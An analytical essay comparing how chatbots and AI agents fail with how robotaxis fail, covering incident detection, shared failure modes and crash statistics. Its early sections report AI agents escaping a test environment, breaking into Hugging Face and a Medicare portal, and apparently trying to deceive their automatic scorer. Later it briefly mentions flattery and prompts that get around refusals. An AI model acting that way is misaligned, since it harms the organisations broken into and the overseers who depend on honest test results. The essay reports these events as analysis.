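Two incidents involving OpenAI's agents show how long detection can take where developers have no such routine. In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills, agents got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face. In the other incident, on 18 June, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent retrieved non-public data, but OpenAI says its review found no evidence of access to patient records (Cyprus Mail, *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal*, 2026).

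| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| The agents' activity | From 8 July, with a peak on 11–13 July | 18 June (19 June in Australia) |
| The affected organisation learns of it | By 16 July, through its own security team | 11 September, from OpenAI's email |
| OpenAI learns that its agents did it | 20 July | August, by the 12th at the latest |
| OpenAI tells others | Public statement, 21 July | Email to the agency, 10 September |

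On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to find out whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later an internal monitoring tool raised an alert, and on 20 July OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible. Forlini reports that OpenAI admitted that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. OpenAI (2026) publicly credited Hugging Face's staff and their software agents with detecting and stopping the activity on Hugging Face's systems.

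Nobody in Australia noticed the Medicare access while it was happening. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the delay in finding and reporting it from emails and text messages that the government later tabled in parliament. OpenAI took up to eight weeks to find the incident, in a review of billions of past training and test runs. It then took about four more weeks to send an email, which went to an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, opened the email about a day and a half later. The prime minister's office learned of it nine days after OpenAI sent it.

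If a five-day rule like NHTSA's had applied from 12 August, OpenAI would have had to tell Australia by 17 August, more than three weeks before it did. The rule would not have shortened the eight weeks before OpenAI found out. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised at an Australian parliamentary hearing on 6 October and said the company had learned "that it is better to inform, even with partial information". NHTSA has applied the same principle to car crashes since 2021.

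The long detection delay came from how OpenAI monitored its agents, which the company was able to change. Kwon told the hearing that OpenAI now watches models in real time during tests, and that an alarm goes off if a model uses the internet in an unintended way. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that this had enabled OpenAI to alert the New South Wales government to a further hack within 48 hours.

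### What slow feedback does to learning

A developer can't correct a mistake it doesn't know about, so the mistake can recur. The Medicare access in June took place 20 days before the main attack on Hugging Face began, but OpenAI found it afterwards, when the attack led it to search its records. If OpenAI had noticed the access at the time, it would have had a strong reason to improve its monitoring before July, though nobody can know whether that would have prevented the attack.

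Late feedback is also harder to use. NHTSA wants crash reports early, while the evidence is fresh. A robotaxi's sensors record the moments before a crash, and engineers can examine what the software detected and predicted. A chatbot developer may have the full conversation but often doesn't know what the user did afterwards. By the time a complaint arrives, the product may have changed. OpenAI says it has withdrawn the model in the epilepsy case, so any lesson from that case helps only if current models share the fault.

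A careful company can look worse than a careless one if the careless one doesn't learn of its errors. NHTSA warns that a manufacturer with good data links may report more crashes than one without them because it knows about more. The same applies to AI developers. Anthropic told the Australian hearing that it had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar breaches of Australian government websites. A developer that had never looked could also say that it knew of none, but this would be much weaker evidence that none had happened.

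Chatbot developers get some feedback quickly, but much of it is about whether people like the answers. A user can rate a reply within seconds, and developers train their models on human preferences of this sort. Any harm from following the advice comes later and outside the conversation, so developers learn more slowly which answers hurt users.

### Do crashes teach developers faster?

Developers probably learn faster from crashes than from diffuse harms, such as growing dependence on a chatbot. A crash happens at a particular time and place and is usually recorded, while dependence has no obvious starting date. Some people would also have become isolated or distressed without the chatbot, so a developer might have to compare large groups of users over months to find out whether it made a difference.

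Companies can also learn from events less serious than crashes. A robotaxi company can study every time its cars braked late or passed too close to someone, which matters because the worst crashes are too rare to learn much from on their own. NHTSA does not receive reports of these near misses, which it declined to require because they would increase the reporting burden, so it learns from far fewer events than the company does. When a chatbot user almost follows bad advice but decides against it, there may be no record of the near miss.

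An error that is noticed quickly can still take a long time to correct. Stillman reports in *US aims to set guardrails for autonomous vehicle behavior* that Waymo's cars have repeatedly failed to slow or stop for school buses. The company also recalled thousands of vehicles and suspended its freeway service after cars drove through construction zones at speed. These errors happened on public roads, in cars full of sensors, but engineers still have to find the cause of such an error, change the software without making the car worse at something else, and test the change in situations the fleet rarely encounters.

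Finding the cause can take a long time in software too. On 21 July, OpenAI said the agents had broken into Hugging Face to obtain the solutions to their test. Five weeks later, METR and Redwood reported that the agents already had a way to produce answers by the time of the attack, and were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could deceive it. A developer that relied on the first explanation might have locked away the solutions and left the agents with the same reason to attack.

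The claim is therefore right about discovery, at least for cars that send their data back to the company, but the evidence that crashes lead to faster correction is weak. It consists of a few prominent cases that don't split clearly between physical and digital systems. The attack on Hugging Face was entirely digital, but it had a clear date and a victim who noticed, and it led OpenAI to change its monitoring within weeks. Those changes made the company much faster at detecting unauthorised access, but its agents still attempted it, as the New South Wales government found out. Waymo's cars also repeated their school-bus errors for a time after those errors had been recorded.

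## Do they fail in the same ways?

Waymo's school-bus errors and the break-ins by OpenAI's agents both recurred after the companies had found them, but that does not show that cars and language models fail for the same reasons. Two experts on automated driving disagree on whether they do. Mary Cummings argued in IEEE Spectrum in 2023 that the AI in cars and the AI in chatbots rest on the same principles, and she drew five lessons from cars for all AI. In Scientific American's *We Need Smarter Driverless Vehicle Regulations*, Steven Shladover, an engineer who has studied transport technology for more than 50 years, saw "fundamental differences" between an LLM that forms sentences and a machine that drives on public roads.

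Cummings's reason is that both systems use statistics to guess what should come next, whether that is a word or a turn of the wheel. She describes LLMs loosely in places, for example as consulting an archive, when a trained model has only its weights. But both systems do learn patterns from examples. Shladover's reasons are mostly about consequences. An error in driving software can kill passengers and other people on the road, so he thinks the software must be much more dependable than an LLM in a phone app. He concludes that it cannot rely entirely on machine learning and also needs explicit guardrails, meaning rules that engineers write and can check.

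Cummings describes how errors arise, and Shladover describes how few errors are acceptable in a given use, so both could be right. Her five lessons about cars are a good way to find out how much the two systems share, because people can check whether each one also holds for chatbots.

### Errors move from drivers to developers

Supporters of self-driving cars often say that human drivers cause 94 percent of crashes. Cummings points out that NHTSA, the source of the figure, described the driver's error as only the last event in a chain of causes. In her view, automation moves human error from the end of the chain to the beginning, where programmers make mistakes that stay hidden until certain conditions trigger them. Her examples include a Pony.ai car that hit a sign in 2021 and a TuSimple truck that hit a concrete barrier in 2022.

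The Cruise car that ran into an articulated bus had a hidden error of this kind. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023), a software release on 12 January 2023, ten weeks before the crash, introduced the fault into 300 cars. A software fault is present in every car that runs the same release, whereas a tired driver endangers only the people around one car. A correction can spread just as fast as the fault, and Cruise updated its whole fleet two days after the crash.

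A faulty chatbot model likewise serves all of its users at once. *RealHarm* (2025), a collection of real failures of language-model products, concludes that the main risk to companies using these models comes from the models' own limits, more than from poor integration or malicious attacks. But "coding" is a misleading word for the source of such errors. Developers' choices about data, training and testing made it possible for ChatGPT to invent court cases, although no one wrote those cases into its code. A chatbot also leaves its user with work to do. The lawyer Steven Schwartz still had to check his brief, so ChatGPT's error added to his own rather than replacing it.

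Moving errors from drivers to developers may still reduce how many there are. For one company, the evidence now supports the claim that self-driving cars would be safer than human drivers, which Cummings doubted. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) cites an analysis by Teoh and colleagues in which Waymo's driverless cars had 68 percent fewer crashes serious enough to report to the police than human drivers in the same areas and years.

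### Failures are hard to predict

Cummings argues that because a learned system's training data cannot include every situation, nobody can list in advance all the ways it will fail. A self-driving car may behave differently on the same stretch of road at different times of day, possibly because of the angle of the sun. An LLM may reply differently when a user changes only the order of the words. Her main example is phantom braking, whose cause was still unknown when she wrote.

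In June 2026 NHTSA closed an investigation, opened in 2022, into unexpected braking in 695,000 Teslas. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) reports 1,182 complaints, typically about a car that lost 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds on a fast road. Many drivers mentioned sunshine and shadows on the road. Some of the data was consistent with Tesla's switch in mid-2021 from radar and cameras to cameras alone. Tesla changed the software in early 2022, and reports eventually fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026. NHTSA identified no collisions and judged the danger low, but it said that closing the case did not rule out a defect.

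Sudden braking has led to collisions elsewhere. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-067* (2024) describes a recall of the software in 1,194 cars. NHTSA had received three reports of rear-end collisions in which a Cruise car braked hard as another road user approached quickly from behind. All three cars had a safety driver on board. Cruise said its software could brake like this if it mispredicted what the road user behind would do, if its sensors lost precision at close range, or if it reacted mistakenly to something ahead.

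Cummings later examined more than 200 crashes involving cars from Cruise, Waymo and Zoox. In nearly half of them, another vehicle hit the self-driving car from behind, about twice the share for human-driven cars, according to Land Line's *Self-driving vehicles not ready for prime time, study suggests* (2025). About half of the crashes involved a car detecting an object that did not exist, and 10 percent came from failing to detect a real one.

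Jang studied the more serious rear-end crashes of 2021 to 2024 and found that robotaxis hit the vehicle in front about 12 times for every 100 times they were hit from behind. For human drivers, the two numbers are equal. Robotaxis therefore rarely run into the car ahead, but it is unclear how often their braking causes others to run into them. In rear-end crashes, 52 percent of robotaxis were standing still at impact, compared with 65 percent of human-driven cars. This doesn't rule out phantom braking, because a car that is still slowing down when it is hit counts as moving.

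Jang's paper also contains a test of Cummings's claim about LLMs, although Jang ran it for another purpose. An LLM, Claude Sonnet 4.6, read companies' crash descriptions and judged whether a reasonable person would report each crash to the police. Jang then edited 50 of the descriptions. Adding an injury, an inflated air bag or another listed reason to report raised the rating in 94 to 100 percent of cases. But edits that the model was told to ignore changed the rating about 18 percent of the time, and renaming the company alone changed it 14 percent of the time.

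In both systems, a detail that should make no difference can change the output, such as a company's name when judging how serious a crash was, or a shadow when judging whether the road is clear. This is the strongest support for Cummings's claim of a shared principle, because both systems learn from examples and can pick up on irrelevant details in them.

### A probability is not a judgement

Cummings's third lesson is that a system can estimate probabilities without being able to assess whether its estimates are good enough to act on. Her example is the Cruise robotaxi that stopped halfway through a left turn because it predicted that an oncoming Prius would turn into its path.

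Cruise defended the decision in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22E-072* (2022). The oncoming car was doing about 40 mph in a 25 mph lane reserved for buses and right turns. The Cruise car's reflexive planner, a safety feature, braked to avoid a frontal collision, and the other driver then left the lane and went straight. The police put most of the fault on that driver. Cruise said this had happened only once in more than 123,560 driverless left turns across oncoming traffic.

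A simple calculation shows how a wrong estimate can lead to a sensible-looking decision. Let *p* be the probability that the other car turns, *F* the harm of a frontal crash if the robotaxi keeps going, and *S* the harm of a crash if it stops and the other car goes straight. Stopping is the better choice when

*pF* > (1 − *p*)*S*, or *p* > *S*/(*F* + *S*)

If a frontal crash would be four times as bad, the robotaxi should stop whenever *p* is above 0.2. Cars in a turning lane usually turn, so the robotaxi's estimate of *p* was probably well above 0.2. But a car rounding a bend of radius *r* at speed *v* needs a sideways acceleration of *v*²/*r*. At 40 mph, or 18 m/s, a bend with a radius of 15 metres requires about 21 m/s², more than twice what ordinary tyres can manage on a dry road. The Prius would have had to slow to about 25 mph first. Cummings is therefore right that it could not turn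 at 40 mph, though Cruise could reply that the driver might have been about to brake.

The crash also exposes a weakness in Shladover's proposal. The reflexive planner was a safeguard, and it braked as intended, but it relied on the same mistaken prediction as the rest of the car. A safeguard cannot correct a mistaken prediction unless it has an independent way to check it.

A chatbot's probabilities are even further from a judgement about safety, because they are estimates of which token comes next. The model can give a high probability to every token in a dangerous dosing schedule. Training on human preferences makes some answers more likely, but the software that picks each token does not factor in the harm of a wrong answer the way the formula above does.

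LLMs can also misjudge which evidence to trust. Jang gave Claude crash descriptions written by the car companies and asked it to work out which vehicle had struck the other, using only the points of contact. Structured data in the crash reports showed that the self-driving car had struck the other vehicle in 26 crashes, but Claude identified only 7 of them. Jang found that the model tended to follow the companies' version of events.

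Some developers now use one kind of system to make up for the weaknesses of the other. Cummings (2021), in *Rethinking the Maturity of Artificial Intelligence in Safety-Critical Settings*, argued that machine learning lacks the top-down reasoning that lets a driver recognise a stop sign half hidden by leaves. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), its cars now use a model trained with Gemini, Google's LLM, to interpret unusual scenes such as a police officer's hand signals. Waymo gives no figures for how well this works and says such models are too slow for real-time control. USC Viterbi's *When Self-Driving Trucks Don’t Know What They Don’t Know* (2025) calls overconfidence a big problem for AI in trucks, drones and robots.

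### Models need maintenance

A model can become outdated as the world changes, so Cummings's fourth lesson is that developers have to keep updating it. She blames the bus crash on a model that used the dimensions of a normal bus. But Cruise told NHTSA that its car detected both sections of the bus, and that the rear section hid the front one as the bus pulled out. When the bus slowed, the software predicted the rear section's motion as if the hidden front were still moving and pulling it along, so the car braked too late. The crash caused moderate damage to the car and no injuries, according to Claims Journal (2023).

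According to Cruise, the January update introduced the fault, so the model had not gone out of date. This makes the crash weaker evidence of distribution shift than Cummings suggests, although a bus blocking the view of its own front section may well have been rare in the training data. The crash is better evidence that maintenance can introduce faults.

Chatbots have both problems. In *514*, an episode of the engineering podcast Embedded, host Elecia White says that Google's Gemini explained established physics well but recommended outdated software libraries when she asked for help with a program. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to the model behind ChatGPT because it flattered users too much. For both technologies, a test result for one version of a model may not hold for the next.

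### One fault can affect a whole system

Cummings's last lesson is about effects beyond the individual car. Cruise cars drove through active firefighting scenes and over fallen power lines, and a firefighter once had to break a window to get the car out of the way. In February 2023, a Waymo car held up traffic on a San Francisco street because someone had not fully closed its back door.

The 20 Cruise cars that trapped a driver when they lost their connection had what engineers call a common-cause failure. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety who taught at Carnegie Mellon University, uses the DC-10 airliner to explain the idea in *Embedded*. The plane had three hydraulic lines so that it could survive the loss of one. But all three ran together, and when a badly secured cargo hatch opened in flight, the floor collapsed and cut them all.

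Products that use the same LLM have a similar weakness. Agents can also affect one another by communicating, as they did on the message board before the attack on Hugging Face. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) includes failures that spread through connected systems in its list of safety risks for agents. The lesson therefore applies to both robotaxis and LLM products, but they spread harm in different ways. Stopped robotaxis block the way even for people who never chose to use one, whereas a chatbot that stops responding doesn't physically obstruct anyone.

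### What follows from a shared principle

Cummings's claim has become truer since she made it. Waymo has replaced many specialised networks with a few large ones, and says their performance improves with more data and computing power, following the same scaling laws that benefit LLM developers. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) reports that Tesla, Wayve and Waabi go further, with "end-to-end" networks that turn raw sensor data directly into steering commands.

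But Waymo says such networks alone did not meet its safety standard. Srikanth Thirumalai, its vice president of onboard software, told Axios that even the best AI models "still hallucinate" and that a car has no refresh button. Axios also notes that Waymo has a commercial interest in this argument, because stricter standards would favour a company with many years of testing.

How much a shared way of learning matters depends on the rest of the system. A robotaxi's sensors measure the same physical scene, and Waymo combines cameras, lidar and radar so that one sensor can make up for another's weakness. If a camera network mistakes a shadow for an object, lidar may show that nothing is there. The car also has a detailed map. A chatbot that answers from its weights has no comparable second source to check its facts against. A chatbot can also search the web, but it may find a page with the same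 error or misread a correct one.

Robotaxis can also have a separate check on each action. Waymo says that an independent layer compares every planned path with physical limits and traffic laws before the car follows it. This sounds like Shladover's guardrail, but Waymo calls the layer "AI-based", so the boundary between learned software and explicit rules is less clear than he suggests. A learned check may share blind spots with the system it checks. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a single foundation model (a large model that serves many purposes) behind the company's driving software, its simulator and the critic that looks for bad driving. The shared model may improve all three, but it could also be a common cause of failure, like the DC-10's hydraulic lines.

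The harm an error could cause determines how much of this protection a system needs. Koopman accepts that all machine learning is statistical, but says that 99 percent accuracy, which is excellent for machine learning, is six nines short of what life-critical uses require. Those uses allow one failure in 100 million instead of one in 100. Engineers can use a shared principle to decide where to look for faults in both kinds of system, but not to work out how many faults will get past the other safeguards or how many are acceptable.

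### Failures of generative models with no close match in cars

Fabricated sources seem similar to phantom braking because both involve something that does not exist, and people call both "hallucination". Koopman thinks the word is wrong for chatbots because it implies that they could know the truth. In his view, a chatbot produces text that fits the statistics of language, whether or not it is true, and he gives the example of invented web addresses that lead nowhere. A false citation also stays on the page and looks like proof, whereas a false object on the road may disappear as the car gets closer. *RealHarm* found that misinformation and fabrication together were the largest category, making up more than a third of the incidents it reviewed.

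Flattery is another failure that comes from how developers train chatbots. If people prefer answers that agree with them, training on their preferences can reward agreement over accuracy. Users can also get a chatbot to change its answer by pushing back. Waymo collects riders' feedback too, but a passenger's opinion does not change how a robotaxi approaches a red light.

Deliberate misuse is mainly a problem for generative models because they can produce something harmful for use elsewhere, such as a fraudulent message. A robotaxi passenger only chooses a destination. When Shladover describes "misuse" of Tesla's driver assistance, he means people who stop watching the road or use the system on unsuitable roads. Tricking the model is a separate problem that affects both cars and chatbots. Cummings describes an experiment in which four black and white stickers made a vision system classify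 a stop sign as a 45 mph speed limit sign, and people can use carefully worded prompts to get around a chatbot's refusals.

### Failures of cars with no close match in chatbots

A car's software can fail because it cannot get a clear view. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) identified nine crashes, one of them fatal, involving Tesla's "Full Self-Driving", which despite its name is a driver-assistance system. It relies only on cameras, which glare and airborne dust can impair. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system failed to recognise the problem or did not warn the driver until immediately before impact. By Tesla's analysis, a later update might have made a difference in three of the nine. In March 2026, NHTSA moved the case to a more advanced stage and widened it to about 3.2 million vehicles, according to Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into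 Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026). Glare and dust cannot degrade the text a chatbot receives, though that text may be misleading or incomplete.

These crashes also involve a failed takeover, in which a driver does not regain control in time. Koopman explains that this is so common because a driver whose car has stopped correctly at a thousand red lights is not ready when it fails to stop at the next one. People who check a chatbot's answers can become complacent for the same reason, but they do not have to take over a moving machine within seconds. Failed takeovers by a driver are not a problem for a robotaxi, since nobody inside is supposed to be ready to drive. In this respect, a chatbot is more like a Tesla on driver assistance than a robotaxi is.

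Driverless cars also lack an action that is always safe. Stopping can block an ambulance, and moving on can be worse. In October 2023, a Cruise car dragged a crash victim who was trapped underneath it and was seriously injured. Shladover writes in *Scientific American* that California withdrew Cruise's permission to run driverless taxis in San Francisco after the company failed to report the event fully and promptly. The next month, Cruise recalled the collision-detection software in 950 vehicles (*Equipment Recall Report*, 2023). A chatbot can usually decline to answer, although this may also do harm if the user is in danger.

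### Can a chatbot do worse than give you nonsense?

A chatbot's text could plausibly lead to a death. The families of Adam Raine and of the woman with epilepsy both allege that ChatGPT contributed to one, though these allegations are unproven. Cummings's claim that a language model may only produce nonsense, whereas a self-driving car can kill people, therefore needs correcting. So does Shladover's contrast between cars and LLMs in desktop and phone apps, which makes a similar assumption.

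People may follow a dosing schedule that is clear, detailed and wrong, but they would probably ignore one that made no sense, so "nonsense" is also the wrong word for the danger. *RealHarm* has a category for systems that encourage self-harm or fail to direct someone to professional help, and a system can do either in fluent language.

Cars still differ from chatbots in that they can injure people who never agreed to rely on them. But a system's use, not its type, should determine how dependable it must be. Koopman recommends asking what losses a chatbot's mistakes could cause and whether the planned protection would work, as engineers already do for cars. A landlord he knows uses a chatbot to write polite emails to difficult tenants, where a mistake would do little harm. An answer about stopping epilepsy medicine should meet a much higher standard.

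### Which failures do they share?

The table compares failures by their causes as well as their appearance. "Car" includes driver assistance where the entry says so.

| Failure mode | Chatbot or agent | Car | How far shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaction to an irrelevant detail | A changed company name alters a rating | A shadow may trigger braking | Shared |
| Trouble with unfamiliar cases | Wrong answers to altered puzzles | Misjudged movement of an articulated bus | Shared |
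| Fault from an update | Excessive flattery after a new release | Late braking after a new release | Shared |
| One fault in many copies | Every product using the model | Every car running the release | Shared |
| Tricks by an outsider | Prompts that get around refusals | Stickers on a road sign | Shared weakness, different methods |
| Something that is not there | An invented source | A phantom object | Partly: other sensors may correct the car |
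| Wrong estimate of what a person will do or needs | Missed signs of distress | Wrong prediction of a turn | Partly: the evidence and time available differ |
| People stop checking | A reader trusts a false answer | A driver stops watching (driver assistance) | Partly: the driver has only seconds |
| Flattery of the user | Agreement at the expense of accuracy | No close match | Distinct |
| Harmful content on request | Text for a fraud | No close match | Distinct |
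| Sensor fault | No close match | Cameras impaired by glare or dust | Distinct |
| Blocked junction | No close match | A stopped car in the way of an ambulance | Distinct |
| Failed takeover | No close match | A driver regains control too late (driver assistance) | Distinct |

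## Can their harms be counted on one scale?

Knowing which failures robotaxis and chatbots share doesn't tell a regulator which of them hurts more people. Deaths and injuries look like a common measure, because people have blamed both technologies for deaths. To rank the two, though, the regulator would need a harm rate for each, and a harm rate requires four things:

1. A defined harm, so that everyone counts the same events.
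2. Exposure, so that heavy use doesn't look like danger.
3. A comparator, which gives the rate to expect without the technology.
4. Attribution, meaning a way to tell which events the technology caused.

Attribution is often the hardest part, but Waymo's record largely avoids it because nobody has to assign blame for each crash. Waymo counts every crash its cars are in, whoever was at fault, and does the same for human drivers. If both drive in similar conditions, crashes that no driver could have avoided should be about equally common in both groups, so the difference between the two crash rates comes from the driving. This method only works if the human drivers are a good comparison group.

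### How Waymo gets to 95 percent

Serious crashes are only one of the harms for which Waymo reports a rate over its 271.3 million driverless miles.

| Harm | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Reported reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Air bag inflates in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
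| Air bag inflates in the Waymo | 0.05 | 1.06 | 95% |

The city figures imply that two of Waymo's three serious crashes were in San Francisco and one was in Phoenix. With so few crashes, luck matters, and the fleet's true average over this distance could plausibly be from 0.6 to 8.8 such crashes (the 95 percent interval). Even 8.8 would be 85 percent below the 58 expected at the human rate, so Waymo's advantage is too large to be luck if the 58 is about right.

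Waymo's researchers calculate the benchmark from police-recorded crashes in the counties where the cars operate and state estimates of the miles people drove there. They count only passenger vehicles on the types of road that Waymo's cars used.

US police recorded about 5.9 million crashes in 2022, involving 10.5 million vehicles. That is 1.9 crashes, or 3.3 crashed vehicles, per million miles. A robotaxi company counts each of its own cars that crashes, so its rate should be compared with the 3.3. Comparing it with the 1.9 would make robotaxis look almost twice as dangerous as they are.

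The researchers divide the recorded rate of injury crashes by 0.68 to correct for the 32 percent that go unreported, which raises the human benchmark from about 2.56 to 3.77 per million miles. Without the correction, Waymo's reduction in injury crashes would be 74 percent instead of 82. Waymo (2026) announced in October that at least 841 people had avoided injury. That figure matches the 841 fewer injury crashes in its data, about 330 of which come from the correction to the human benchmark. The serious-injury benchmark has no such correction, so Waymo's advantage there may be larger than the table shows.

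Location makes a bigger difference. The benchmark for serious crashes is 0.39 per million miles in San Francisco and 0.10 in Phoenix. Crash rates also vary within a city, so the researchers weight each area by its share of Waymo's miles. People crash more often late at night, but the researchers cannot adjust for time of day because the human mileage data are annual averages. None of Waymo's cities gets much snow, so the record contains almost no evidence about driving in snow.

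Waymo says its method follows the RAVE checklist (Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation), a set of recommended practices for such studies. According to *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026), the checklist asks researchers to ensure that crashes and miles match, and to account for geography, road type and operating conditions. It also recommends reporting crashes per mile, because miles per crash can mislead. For example, a fleet that averages 1 million miles between crashes, compared with 750,000 for human drivers, has 25 percent fewer crashes per mile. A fleet that averages 500,000 miles, compared with 250,000 for human drivers, has 50 percent fewer, although the difference is 250,000 miles in both cases.

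The checklist is not fully independent of Waymo, the company it helps to judge. Its first author, Scanlon, also led the paper that Waymo uses as the basis for its benchmark, and Waymo's researchers wrote the main studies of its crash rate. Those studies were peer-reviewed, and Waymo publishes the data so that others can repeat the calculation, but outsiders have to trust its mileage figures. According to Quartz's summary of a Los Angeles Times report, the main complaints of critics and analysts are that the cars drive only on city roads the company has already mapped, that there are few severe crashes to analyse, and that most of the evidence comes from Waymo or its partners.

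### What independent researchers found

The study that Jang cited for a 68 percent reduction in crashes addresses the last complaint. It comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by US insurers. Waymo had accounted for unreported crashes by adding crashes to human drivers' count. In the IIHS study, *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) instead removed trivial crashes from the robotaxis' count.

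The researchers began with 1,692 reports companies sent to NHTSA from July 2021 to December 2024. Merging duplicates left 977 incidents. They then excluded incidents that happened on private property, had a person driving, or were not really crashes, such as a parking gate's arm hitting a car. For the remaining 736, they read the company's description and asked whether a reasonable person would have told the police. They answered yes or maybe for 159.

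Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of those crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas. The 95 percent interval for the reduction is 60 to 75 percent. For crashes with injuries, Waymo's rate was 81 percent lower, close to the company's own figure of 82 percent.

The San Francisco figures show that the close match is partly a coincidence. Teoh and colleagues put the human rate there at 1.27 injury crashes per million miles, while Waymo's benchmark is 6.71. Correcting for unreported crashes would raise 1.27 only to about 1.87. Much of the remaining gap probably arises because Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area, while Waymo gives extra weight to the districts where its cars drive most. Waymo's cars had 76 percent fewer injury crashes than people by the IIHS figures and 90 percent fewer by Waymo's. Both results favour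 Waymo, but the benchmark can vary fivefold, so a figure as exact as 95 percent deserves some caution.

When one group is much larger than the other, nearly all the uncertainty in comparing them comes from the smaller one. The imbalance therefore matters little in the study that Jalopnik's *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers* criticized for comparing a few dozen Waymo crashes with millions by human drivers. Waymo gives the example of an exam that 30 percent of pupils fail. If only 1 pupil fails in a class of 20, the class has done significantly better than the rest, whether the rest number 1,000 or 100,000. A small sample is a problem for individual cities, however. In Austin, where Waymo's crash rate was 3 percent higher than the human rate, it had only 2 crashes.

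Nobody can do this calculation for other robotaxi companies. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) explains that companies must report crashes but not miles driven, and only Waymo volunteers the mileage needed for the comparison. Teoh and colleagues want NHTSA to require every company to report monthly mileage.

Because mileage data was missing, Jang compared the types of crashes that robotaxis and human drivers have. Single-vehicle crashes and crashes in which one car turns across another's path each made up a much smaller share of robotaxi crashes than of human ones. These shares can't show whether a company's cars crash more or less often than people do, because a small share of one type may only mean that other types are common.

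Jang also found that a reasonable-looking definition of harm can fail. Researchers often treat a tow as a sign of a serious crash. NHTSA's reports include 791 crashes after which only the robotaxi was towed and 159 after which only the other vehicle was. Damage is unlikely to explain the difference, since the robotaxi is usually the stationary car that someone else hits. Companies tow any robotaxi that cannot resume driving by itself, even if the damage is slight.

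### What a lower crash rate leaves out

When a robotaxi crashes empty, it has no occupants to injure, which reduces injuries but isn't evidence of better driving. Of the 64 Waymo crashes in the IIHS study, 31 involved an empty car. Jang found that, in the more serious crashes of driverless cars, someone was hurt in 14 percent if the robotaxi was empty and 44 percent if it was occupied, compared with 66 percent for human-driven vehicles. By Jang's calculation, empty cars explain about 42 percent of the apparent gap in severity. Waymo replies that air bags inflate whether or not anyone is aboard, and that crashes in which air bags inflate have fallen by about as much as crashes with injuries. This is a good reply to the suggestion that empty cars account for the whole result.

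The human benchmark also includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. Teoh and colleagues point out that it measures how people drive, not how well they could, and that a robotaxi could beat it and still be unsafe. Waymo has no benchmark for sober, attentive drivers because nobody knows how many miles those drivers travel.

*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study in which the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo analyzed insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles. Waymo had 92 percent fewer injury claims than drivers in general and 90 percent fewer than drivers of the latest cars. The safety features of new ordinary cars therefore explain little of Waymo's advantage.

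Per-mile rates also don't reflect how many miles people travel. In Streetsblog NYC's *Waymo Is Not In The 'Vision Zero' Toolbox* (2026), the transport writer David Zipper warns that robotaxis may lead people to take more car trips or to give up public transport. The article also reports that traffic injuries in San Francisco rose from 2,896 in 2023 to 2,907 in 2025, an increase of 0.4 percent, not the 2.6 percent it states. City totals can't yet show whether robotaxis raise or lower injuries overall, because Waymo drove only about 0.02 percent of the miles in its areas in the IIHS study, too few to affect the totals noticeably.

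Whether Waymo reduces injuries depends on how much human driving it replaces. If a Waymo mile carries 18 percent of the injury risk of a human-driven mile, then 100 Waymo miles carry as much risk as 18 human-driven ones, and they increase injuries unless they replace at least 18 miles of human driving. Waymo's argument that it would have to increase all driving by more than 80 percent before crashes rose overall therefore uses the wrong test. Streetsblog NYC says the company offered no proof that it was getting people out of their own cars.

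### How many miles would it take to show fewer deaths?

Waymo doesn't report deaths separately, because it says its cars haven't driven far enough for a meaningful comparison. A statistical shortcut called the *rule of three* shows roughly how far is enough. If fatal crashes happen at an average rate of *r* per mile, the probability of having none in *n* miles is

*P*(none) = e^(−*rn*)

If a fleet averages *r* fatal crashes per mile, its chance of driving *n* miles without one falls to 5 percent when *rn* is about 3. So if a fleet drives *n* miles without a fatal crash, researchers can be 95 percent confident that its true rate is below 3/*n*.

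More than 39,000 people die on US roads each year, according to a newspaper article quoted in *AI vs. Human Drivers* on Schneier on Security. Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year, so the rate is about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) finds that the rate has stayed between about 1.1 and 1.4 since 2014. At a rate of 1.2, a fleet would have to drive 250 million miles without a death to show that it is no worse than the average driver.

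Shladover gives the same sort of figure in hours in Scientific American. He calculates that US drivers have one fatal crash in every 3.6 million hours of driving and one injury crash in every 61,000. At those rates, a car driving day and night would average 411 years between fatal crashes and seven years between injury crashes. Even a test fleet of 100 such cars would average only one fatal crash about every four years.

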